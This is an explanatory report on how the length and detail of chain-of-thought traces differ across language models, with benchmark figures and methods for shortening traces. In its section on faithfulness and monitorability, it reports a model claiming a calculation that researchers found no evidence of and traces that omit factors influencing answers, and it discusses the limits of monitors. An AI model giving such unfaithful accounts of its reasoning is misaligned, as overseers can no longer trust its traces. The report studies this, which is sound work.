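# How the level of detail in chain-of-thought reasoning varies across language models, and what it means for their reliability

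## What is a chain of thought, and what does its level of detail consist of?

A chain of thought, or trace for short, is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it gives its final answer. A trace can be three lines of arithmetic or tens of thousands of words, and it may contain plans, calculations, false starts and checks. Developers first took an interest in traces because they made models' answers better. Some developers now also read traces, or have other models read them, to catch cheating and other misbehaviour.

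Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it runs the question and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers of computation, which is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a model that has to answer at once uses as many for a competition problem as for 2 + 2. A model can get around that limit by writing something down before it answers.

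### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) started from this limit in *Show Your Work*. They trained models to do long addition by writing out the steps in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, before giving the answer, 86. The models trained on numbers of up to eight digits and were also tested on numbers of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while larger models with a scratchpad did better than smaller ones.

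Soon afterwards, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed a similar effect without additional training. The prompt included eight example problems with solutions worked out in ordinary sentences, and large models solved new problems in the same way. In the paper's first example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gained nothing, because they wrote fluent but illogical chains.

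A reasoning model needs no worked examples. Its developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored every attempt on two things: whether the final answer was right, and whether the reasoning stood between the required markers. Training then made the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to

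(score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer. Each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The score did not take length into account, and nobody graded the reasoning. The traces still grew to thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became common where the model went back over its work. Presumably attempts that included a check or a second approach reached the right answer more often, so training favoured them. Over the training run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, length and accuracy both jumped.

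Training of this kind also does not reward readability. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

### Four things that "detail" can mean

People who call a trace detailed may mean any of four things. Trace length is the total number of tokens. Granularity is how finely the trace divides the problem into steps. Verbosity is how many tokens it uses to express a given piece of reasoning. Completeness is whether it mentions every factor and operation that the answer depends on.

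A small problem shows the difference between them. A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. She drops 6 rolls and sells the rest for 2 euros each. How much money does she take in? The table gives four traces that all reach the correct answer, 84 euros. Each arithmetic operation counts as a step, and anything between two spaces counts as a word. The word count roughly stands in for the token count.

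| Trace | Text | Steps | Words | Words per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 6 = 42. 42 × 2 = 84. | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| Finely divided | 10 × 4 = 40. 2 × 4 = 8. 40 + 8 = 48. 48 − 6 = 42. 40 × 2 = 80. 2 × 2 = 4. 80 + 4 = 84. | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| Wordy | The baker starts with 4 trays of 12 rolls, which makes 48 rolls altogether. She drops 6 of them, leaving 42 to sell. At 2 euros for each roll, she takes 84 euros in total. | 3 | 35 | about 12 |
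| Long but incomplete | First I need the number of rolls. There are 4 trays, and every tray holds 12 rolls, so the baker has 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. To check: 12 + 12 = 24, and 24 + 24 = 48, which agrees. Each roll sells for 2 euros, so I multiply the number of rolls sold by 2. The baker takes 84 euros. | 4 | 63 | about 16 |

The finely divided trace and the wordy one are equally long, but the finely divided trace breaks the multiplications into steps a child could do and is as clipped as the terse trace, while the wordy one writes out the terse trace's three operations in sentences. The incomplete trace leaves out the 6 dropped rolls, although it is by far the longest and looks the most careful because it even checks a multiplication. Anyone who follows its steps gets 96 euros, which is wrong, even though its last line is correct.

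To vary verbosity alone, researchers have to keep everything else the same. In one experiment in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) did this by turning each arithmetic trace into a graph, where each calculation is a node and links show which results feed into which. If a short and a long trace have the same graph and the same intermediate values, the extra words have added no arithmetic. The baker's terse and wordy traces would pass this test, but the finely divided one would not.

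Outside arithmetic, steps are harder to count because a raw trace has no step markers. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) therefore instructed six reasoning models to label their steps on 100 programming tasks. They counted steps and words per step separately, and had 21 people judge the quality of the reasoning. The models averaged between 5 and 8.2 steps per task. Gaps in the reasoning were the most common fault, making up 44.5% of the problems the researchers catalogued, and were typically failures to handle unusual inputs. Because the models wrote these steps on instruction, the counts describe a tidied account and are weak evidence of how long or how finely divided the raw traces were.

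Completeness also needs a limit. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a trace recording every influence in full would amount to a transcript of the entire forward pass, which no one could use. They ask only for the key factors. Nobody would argue about which those are in the baker's problem, but people might well disagree in a medical diagnosis, and Bürger and colleagues concede that the notion is underspecified.

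### Right answers and readable behaviour

Someone who calls a model reliable may mean that its answers are right, or that a reader can tell from the trace how the model behaved and why. A trace can meet either standard without meeting the other. The baker's incomplete trace has the right answer but would mislead anyone trying to reconstruct how the model reached it. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which Google's LaMDA model reached correct answers on GSM8K, and found two where the reasoning was wrong and the answer was right by coincidence. They also read 50 traces with wrong answers. In 46% of those, the reasoning was nearly correct, apart from a slip in calculation, a misplaced symbol or one missing step, so a reader would have a good chance of seeing where it went wrong.

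A chain of thought is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares a test of faithfulness to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. If the note influenced the student's choice, the student's written reasoning is faithful only if it mentions the note, however good the rest of the argument looks.

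A trace can be legible and still unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem called for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity that represented the square root of 64, the intermediate step in the model's written reasoning. When a problem called for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. They could have missed it, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The written working looks equally sound in both cases. Explanations the model gives afterward can also be unfaithful. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, but internally one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

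A chain of thought can also be complete but impossible for the reader to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is close to completeness. Coverage measures whether a person with the user's expertise could get from the trace to the same output without supplying any substantial step. A trace in a language other than the user's gets the lowest score for legibility, but it can get the highest score for coverage if a translator would find every step there. Neither score goes down just because a trace is long-winded or explores a dead end.

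Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. Much recent work therefore has the more modest aim of measuring monitorability. A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's traces or actions to detect some property, such as cheating. Monitorability is how accurately the monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from what it sees. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), it improves when the monitor is more capable and when the model's reasoning is easier to understand. It also depends on the property being predicted. From the baker's incomplete trace, a monitor can predict whether the model checked its multiplication, but not whether the dropped rolls affected its answer.

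Bürger and colleagues found a less artificial case in a hard diagnosis task. They looked at correct diagnoses that the model almost never gave when it had to answer without a trace, so it needed the trace to reach them. By adding and removing details of the patient, they estimated that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of these answers. This influence almost never appeared in the traces. A doctor could follow the argument the model had needed to reach its diagnosis and still not learn that the patient's sex had influenced it.

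### Why writing steps might help at all

There are two explanations for why a trace improves answers, which Wang and Reid call the semantic-trace and forward-pass-computation hypotheses. The first is that the model uses the facts, operations and intermediate results in the trace when it writes the answer. The second is that the extra tokens help regardless of their content, because each one adds a forward pass and therefore more computation before the model answers.

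Both the computation account and the content account were present from the start. Nye and colleagues suggested that a scratchpad lets a model process a hard problem for longer, which is the computation account. For the content account, they suggested that the model can store intermediate results in the scratchpad and look them up again, and that writing a result down as a definite symbol keeps small errors from building up.

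The design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, gives some support to each. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. This makes the written tokens necessary for some problems, but they may not mean what a human reader would take them to mean, and they may not include all the relevant reasoning.

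The two accounts lead to different predictions about the baker's four traces. Suppose a model had to give its answer after reading each trace with the last result removed. If only the content of a trace improves the answer, the wordy trace should help no more than the terse one, since both contain the same three operations. If only the extra computation improves it, the wordy trace should help about as much as the finely divided one, which is equally long, and the trace that leaves out the dropped rolls should help most. Wei and colleagues ran an early version of this test and found that a row of dots in place of reasoning did little to improve accuracy, though later experiments have complicated that finding. In ordinary use the two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that writes more tokens usually also writes down more intermediate results.

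## How much do traces differ between models, and how much of them can users see?

Two models can reach the same correct answer even when one's trace is several times longer than the other's. Researchers usually compare models by output tokens, which include both the trace and the final answer, because providers report and charge for these tokens even when they hide the trace. Models divide text into tokens differently, but this has little effect on the comparison. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which tests models on high-school exam questions, token counts for the same prompt differed by less than 9% between models, while output lengths differed about fivefold.

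### Tokens per problem

Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) compares 96 models and settings on the 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran each of them on every question eight times. The table shows some of the results as of April 2026. Vals AI no longer adds new models to the benchmark because the best ones already get nearly every question right.

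| Model | Type | Tokens per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No reasoning training | 1,310 | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No reasoning training | 1,400 | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No reasoning training | 3,740 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | No reasoning training | 6,360 | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open reasoning model | 9,980 | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open reasoning model | 13,280 | 84.0% |
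| gpt-oss-120b | Open reasoning model | 17,750 | 92.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open reasoning model | 21,500 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed reasoning model | 9,320 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed reasoning model | 10,690 | 98.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed reasoning model | 23,050 | 95.6% |

Turning on a model's reasoning mode can make its output much longer. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1,310 tokens with the mode off and 17,740 with it on. But models sometimes write just as much without a reasoning mode. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, wrote slightly more than OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which got twice as many questions right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 17,000 tokens whether its reasoning mode was on or off, presumably because it worked through the problem in its answer when the mode was off.

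High-scoring models also differ a lot in how many tokens they use. Among the twelve entries that scored above 94% and have a token count, the average ranged from 7,740 tokens for Meta's Muse Spark to 31,290 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which uses data from mid-2025, reported that open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The AIME results include exceptions to this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, used more tokens than the open Kimi K2.5, and R1, which is also open, used less than half as many as either.

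Models write more on harder problems. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved. Nearly all the models ran at the highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 22,200 output tokens per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol 37,100, Kimi K3 48,400, DeepSeek V4 Pro 61,800 and Claude Opus 4.6 80,300. Opus 4.6 wrote 3.6 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with about twice as much on AIME. Token counts also varied widely from problem to problem. GLM 5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, used 13,776 tokens on one problem that it solved and 53,593 on a similarly difficult one that it failed to solve.

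For newer models, the available figures mix trace length with other things. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000, with the same overall score. Some of those tasks require many turns. In one set of office tasks, Astra took 24 turns per task and Fable 5.1 took 60, so part of the gap comes from Astra taking fewer turns rather than reasoning more briefly in each one.

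### Is length a trait of the model?

A ranking of models by token count on one benchmark may not hold on another. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) gives token counts for two collections of olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and IMO-Bench. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 17,645 tokens on OlympiadBench, more than twice GPT-5's 6,742. On IMO-Bench it averaged 8,885, about half of GPT-5's 17,578.

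Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for a more general pattern by dividing the number of tokens a model used by the amount of work the problem required. They tested 25 models on puzzles in which several people's attributes change according to a list of rules, and the model has to give one person's final state. They measured work as the number of conditions to check plus the number of changes that affect that person. The models averaged between 13.7 and 127 tokens per unit of work. At those rates, a puzzle with 100 conditions and 20 relevant changes would take the least verbose model about 1,600 tokens and the most verbose about 15,000. The real spread may be wider, because the researchers cut models off at 32,768 tokens, including the question.

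Kaiser and colleagues compared 14 open models on these puzzles and on three other tests of school arithmetic, logical proofs and grid puzzles. Models that used many tokens per unit of work on one test tended to do so on the others, with rank correlations between pairs of tests ranging from 0.43 to 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation). So a model does seem to have a typical level of verbosity, but it varies enough between tests to allow reversals like the one between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

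Tokens per unit of work reflects repetition as well as wordiness. A model that checks every condition twice would double its figure without using more words per check. Nous Research published traces that show both effects. On an easy AIME problem about apples on six trees, an updated version of R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. R1 wrote out the same sequence of terms twice, copied its equations onto separate lines, and continued for more than 30 lines after reaching the answer. The gpt-oss trace used short sentence fragments and ended with a brief check.

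### Long traces for easy questions

A longer trace may simply reflect more careful checking, which many models do even when a question doesn't need it. When Nous Research asked models which continent Brazil is on, R1's trace included the answer, a double-check, speculation about whether the question came from a school assignment, and a possible mention of the southern hemisphere. The gpt-oss trace contained only a restatement of the question and the answer.

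Overthinking means continuing to reason after it has stopped helping. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models for both overthinking and its opposite. Most of the easy questions were written by a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, which was given 72 subjects to cover. The researchers kept only the questions it then answered correctly eight times out of eight, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre rod. For the hard half, they chose 11 kinds of puzzle on which a very small reasoning model beat a much larger model with its reasoning turned off, and added competition mathematics.

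| Model | Reasoning tokens, easy | Correct, easy | Tokens, hard | Correct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning off | 0 | 96.9% | 1,501 | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 1,632 | 98.3% | 12,057 | 55.5% |
| Magistral Small | 3,303 | 95.7% | 16,788 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 706 | 99.3% | 14,035 | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 154 | 97.1% | 4,968 | 57.9% |
| o3 | 235 | 97.5% | 6,273 | 65.0% |

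With reasoning on, Qwen3 used 1,632 tokens per easy question to gain 1.4 percentage points. All the reasoning models wrote more on hard questions, but by very different amounts. gpt-oss-120b wrote 32 times as much on the hard half as on the easy half, while Mistral's Magistral Small wrote only five times as much. That may also be why gpt-oss-120b's traces are so short on the apple problem and so long in the Vals AI table, although a higher effort setting could have contributed.

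To score the easy half, Aggarwal and colleagues gave a correct answer that took *k* reasoning tokens about

1 − *k*/1,000

points, and nothing if it took 1,000 or more. An answer after 250 tokens therefore earned 0.75. They combined the average with accuracy on the hard half in a way that stays close to the lower of the two. The best model, o3, got 71.1 out of 100. Qwen3 got 23.2 with reasoning on and 31.7 with it off, so it did poorly either way. The 1,000-token limit is a matter of taste, and a user who pays little for tokens and doesn't mind waiting could reasonably choose a higher one. The raw counts are more informative than the score.

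The number of extra tokens also depended on superficial features of the questions. Each irrelevant answer option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the traces by about 42 tokens. Simple factual questions with numerical answers led to much longer traces than other simple questions, usually with no gain in accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematics has led models to treat any number as a sign that they need to calculate.

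### Short traces for hard questions

Most of the evidence for too little reasoning in *OptimalThinkingBench* concerns models with no separate trace, and the researchers chose the puzzles because such models do badly on them. Reasoning models can fall short in a different way, as Shojaee and colleagues found when they gave them increasingly complex puzzles. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the traces grew with complexity up to a point and then became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. The models included R1 and o3-mini, which are now old. But even at its highest effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only about twice as many tokens on Wang and colleagues' mostly unsolved problems as on a high-school competition, and Wang and colleagues also report models giving up early. More tokens might not have helped,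 though, because the problems were so hard.

A problem's familiarity may affect trace length as much as its difficulty does. Hu and colleagues cite work by Palod and colleagues in which trace length often reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data, rather than how much computation it needed. Nous Research found something similar with the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about three doors. Models wrote short traces for the standard version and much longer ones for altered versions. But when Nous Research changed the numbers in two AIME problems, trace length stayed about the same. A model can recall the answer to a well-known puzzle, but it probably has to work through an AIME problem whether or not it has seen the problem before.

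### Where the default length comes from

Much of a model's default trace length comes from training that does not target length. Such training lengthened R1-Zero's traces, but it does not always have that effect. In work that Hu and colleagues review, outputs shortened while the models learned basic skills, then lengthened as they learned to link those skills into plans. The University of Illinois' *When More Reasoning is Actually Less* (2025) describes arithmetic experiments by Wu and colleagues in which traces shortened throughout training as accuracy rose. Rewarding right answers favours the length that produces them most often, which depends on the model and the problems.

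The formula that turns rewards into training can also bias the length of traces. Some versions divide each attempt's weight by its number of tokens. In the earlier example of 16 attempts, a wrong attempt had a weight of about −0.6. That works out to −0.0006 per token if the attempt is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.00006 if it is 10,000. Training therefore discourages each token less in a long wrong attempt than in a short one, so wrong attempts can get longer. Among correct attempts, the same division favours short ones. A cap on length also pushes towards shorter traces, because an attempt that reaches the cap before giving an answer counts as wrong. This may partly explain why R1-Zero's traces jumped in length when DeepSeek raised its cap.

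Many smaller models learn how long their traces should be by imitating another model's. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on R1's traces. On the hard half of *OptimalThinkingBench*, it averaged 11,763 tokens, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size averaged 1,370. The choice of teacher seems to matter too. DeepSeek also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on traces from the updated R1, and it wrote 13% more on the hard questions than Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size.

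Small models may also write more because the same problem is harder for them. On AIME, GPT-5.4 Mini used three times as many tokens as GPT-5.4, and gpt-oss-20b used twice as many as gpt-oss-120b. But the even smaller GPT-5.4 Nano used slightly fewer tokens than GPT-5.4.

Finally, developers can deliberately shorten traces, for example by penalizing length during training. Nous Research found that successive closed models had used fewer tokens while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models had used more, and guessed that the closed providers were cutting costs. Token use has continued to fall at OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on the same tests.

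### What the user sees

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole trace, because the trace is part of the text the model produces. Providers of closed models usually withhold it. According to Nous Research, they do so to stop competitors from training models on it, the way DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's traces. Many of these providers have a second model summarize the trace. Some interfaces leave out even the summary unless a developer asks for it, as OpenAI's and Google's did in 2025.

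Nous Research estimated how much of the generated text each provider showed by dividing the number of characters it returned, including the final answer, by the number of tokens it charged for. Ordinary text has a little over three characters per token, so a much lower figure means some of the text is missing.

| Models, mid-2025 | Characters shown per token charged | Likely form of the trace |
|---|---|---|
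| Open-weight models | 3 to 3.4 | Complete |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | Mostly complete, perhaps filtered |
| Gemini models | About 1 | Condensed to about a third |
| OpenAI models and other Claude models | 0.3 | Short summary |

Researchers still had little access to closed models' traces in 2026. Kaiser and colleagues could examine visible traces for only 12 of their 25 models. Wang and colleagues sorted passages of reasoning into categories such as planning, exploration and checking, but only for the open-weight models.

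Readers can infer little about a trace from how detailed its summary is. The text that users saw got longer as the trace did for the Gemini models, but not for OpenAI's models or the newer Claude models, whose users might see a few paragraphs whether the model had written 2,000 tokens or 20,000. Summarising can change the other kinds of detail just as much. "I worked out how many rolls were left and multiplied by the price" would be a fair summary of the baker's terse trace, the wordy one or the finely divided one. If a summary leaves out a factor, the reader cannot tell whether the model never wrote it down or the summariser dropped it. A tidy summary may also come from a trace full of false starts.

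Even the length of a hidden trace can be hard to find out. Nous Research found that some providers' counts of reasoning tokens were unreliable. For Claude models the count covered only the summary, and for some others it was larger than the total output. Published comparisons can contain similar errors. Vals AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2,830 tokens per AIME question, but that count most likely leaves out the hidden trace. The model averaged 14,416 tokens on Kaiser and colleagues' puzzles. It also took 144 seconds per AIME question, so a count of 2,830 would mean it wrote only about 20 tokens a second, compared with about 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

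## How is the level of detail turned up or down?

Training determines a model's usual trace length, but users and developers can change it. The easiest way is to reword the prompt. Providers also offer settings for how long a model reasons, and anyone who runs a model themselves can cut a trace off or make it continue. Developers can retrain the model to write less, usually by adding a length penalty to the reward.

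### Prompts

In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step but use at most five words per step, though they didn't enforce the limit. One example asks how many lollipops Jason gave Denny if he started with 20 and has 12 left. An ordinary trace works through the subtraction in a numbered list of sentences, while the draft reads "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". The researchers tested the prompt on GSM8K both without worked examples and with ones they had written by hand in the same clipped style.

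| Model and prompt | Correct, with examples | Tokens | Correct, without examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 53.3% | 1 | 56.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary trace | 95.4% | 205 | 94.8% | 278 |
| GPT-4o, draft | 91.1% | 44 | 84.4% | 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | 64.6% | 1 | 61.9% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ordinary trace | 95.8% | 190 | 90.4% | 249 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, draft | 91.4% | 40 | 65.5% | 74 |

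With examples, drafts used nearly 80% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Without examples, Claude's drafts were almost twice as long, yet it was barely more accurate than when it answered at once, so a lack of tokens can't explain the poor result. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen little text in this style and so need examples to write useful drafts. Small models also lost more accuracy, with Llama 3.2 3B falling from 70.7% to 52.5%. On questions about sports, though, Claude's output shrank from 189 tokens to 14 and its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3%. Both large models date from 2024 and neither wrote a long trace by default, so a word limit might work differently on a reasoning model.

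The five-word limit restricts verbosity but not granularity, because the model can still take any number of steps. The baker's terse trace and finely divided trace would both satisfy the instruction. To change granularity, a user can ask for smaller or larger steps, or supply worked examples that divide problems more or less finely. In practice, verbosity and granularity are hard to change separately. The models Xu and colleagues tested may have skipped steps to save words, which would help explain the lost accuracy, but the study did not count steps.

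A prompt can also limit the length of the whole trace, to 50 tokens for example. Xu and colleagues cite Han and colleagues, who found that models often ran far past a limit that was too low to be practical. To address this, Han and colleagues had a model first estimate a suitable budget for each problem, but this takes an extra model call and works only if the estimate is good.

### Effort levels and token budgets

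Reasoning-effort settings usually offer a few levels, such as low, medium and high. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the level is a line of text in the instructions that come before the user's question, and OpenAI trained the models to write longer traces at higher levels. At any given level, the length of a trace still varies with the problem. Providers of closed models disclose less about how their settings work.

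A token budget sets the amount of reasoning as a number rather than a level. Software can enforce it by stopping the model, or the model can learn to aim for it. *L1*, by Aggarwal and Welleck, is an early example of the second approach. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the prompt includes an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, and the training reward depends on both the answer and how closely the model keeps to that number. One version aims for the exact number and another treats it as a maximum.

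A budget that suits easy problems can be too tight for hard ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter L1 model with the Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning trained on R1's traces. Over five mathematics tests, L1 used about 60% fewer tokens and scored 5.2 points lower. The exact-length version lost only 1.1 points on MATH-500, a set of moderately hard problems, but on the harder AIME 2024 it scored 43.5% with about 4,000 tokens, while the distilled model scored 52.3% with 10,600. The loss is not always so large. In *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a smaller L1 model scored only 1.1 points below the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on four sets of competition problems, with 82% fewer tokens.

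Effort levels and token budgets don't specify which kind of detail should change. To save 1,000 tokens, a model could use shorter sentences, merge steps, skip its checks or leave out a second approach.

### Forcing a trace to stop or continue

A reasoning model normally ends its trace by writing a marker, then gives the answer. Software that controls the model's output can change when this happens. *s1* (2025), by Muennighoff and colleagues, is an early example and called the technique budget forcing. According to *LEASH*, by Li and colleagues, it uses phrases such as "Final Answer" to end the reasoning or "Wait" to extend it. The technique needs no retraining, but it requires access to the text while the model is writing, which users of closed models rarely have.

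A simpler version stops the model at a fixed limit and counts an unfinished answer as wrong. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, tried limits from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens as a baseline for their own method. This baseline seemed to work better than training a model to imitate its shortest correct attempts or to prefer its shortest correct attempt to its longest.

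Ideally, a model would stop reasoning soon after it finds the right answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how much of a reasoning trace comes before the first correct answer. On five mathematics tests, the share averaged 57.5% for Qwen3-32B and 65.3% for R1, so more than a third of each model's reasoning came after that point. The researchers could locate it only because they knew the correct answers. A user's software can't tell whether the first answer in a trace is right, and if it is wrong, later checking may correct it. Some methods therefore watch for indirect signs, such as an answer that stops changing.

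Forcing a model to stop changes where its trace ends, but not how granular or verbose the earlier text is. Forcing it to continue adds text, though the model may have nothing useful to add. Ghosal and colleagues found that appending "Wait" made models' answers more varied and, past a certain point, less accurate.

### Training with a length penalty

A length penalty changes the model itself, so that it writes shorter traces without any special prompt. In Arora and Zanette's version, the model attempts each training problem eight times. A wrong attempt earns 0. A correct attempt earns

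1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct attempts at the same problem. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, a correct trace of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer about 0.85. Even an extremely long correct trace earns at least 0.80, so being right always pays more than being wrong. Because the formula compares attempts only with others at the same problem, a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens does not put its traces at a disadvantage against those for an easy one.

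The penalty depends only on length. Suppose the baker's four traces are the correct attempts at one problem. Their lengths have a mean of 37 words and a standard deviation of about 17.

| Trace | Words | Reward with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 15 | 0.96 |
| Finely divided | 35 | 0.91 |
| Wordy | 35 | 0.91 |
| Long but incomplete | 63 | 0.84 |

The finely divided trace and the wordy one get the same reward, even though the wordy one could be shortened just by cutting words, while the finely divided one would have to merge steps. The incomplete trace gets the lowest reward because it is long. Leaving out the dropped rolls doesn't lower its reward, and a shorter trace with the same omission would get a higher one.

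Arora and Zanette applied the penalty to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model for only 100 training steps. With α = 0.1, traces on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1 point. With α = 0.2, traces on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2 points. Traces shrank by a larger percentage on easy problems. Compared with the same training without a penalty, α = 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K and 22% on AIME. When asked what 1 + 1 is, the original model wrote more than a page, while one of the penalised models answered within a few tokens.

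The same penalty can have a much stronger effect if the rest of the training is set up differently. DeepSeek's formula for R1-Zero divided each attempt's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all the attempts at an easy problem are correct, with rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation α/√12, so the shortest attempt gets a weight of

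(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73,

whatever α is. Turning α down no longer weakens the pressure to be brief on such problems. When Arora and Zanette tried this, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left the division out.

### Penalties that adapt

Several later methods try to encourage shorter traces only where this does little harm. LEASH sets a target length and penalises correct traces in proportion to how far they exceed it. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a penalty strength of 0.1, a correct trace of 8,000 tokens earns 0.9 instead of 1. After each round of training, the penalty strength goes up if the average trace is over the target and down if it is under. In one run, the penalty strength peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, because the model had learned to stay under the target.

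*Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lazy length penalty" that starts only once accuracy is rising steadily during training. It applies only to correct traces that are longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set margin.

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) penalises length only on problems the model has mastered, meaning that all eight of its attempts are correct. Attempts up to the median length lose no points, the longest loses one point, and those in between lose a proportional amount. If the median is 10,000 tokens and the longest attempt is 20,000, an attempt of 15,000 loses half a point. The measured length includes the final answer, because otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning there.

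Cheng and colleagues' LC-R1 targets the part of the trace that follows the correct answer. During training, it uses a second model to find where that answer first appears, then rewards the trained model for ending there and penalises it for ending sooner. This removes repeated checks, while a general reward for brevity shortens the rest of the trace.

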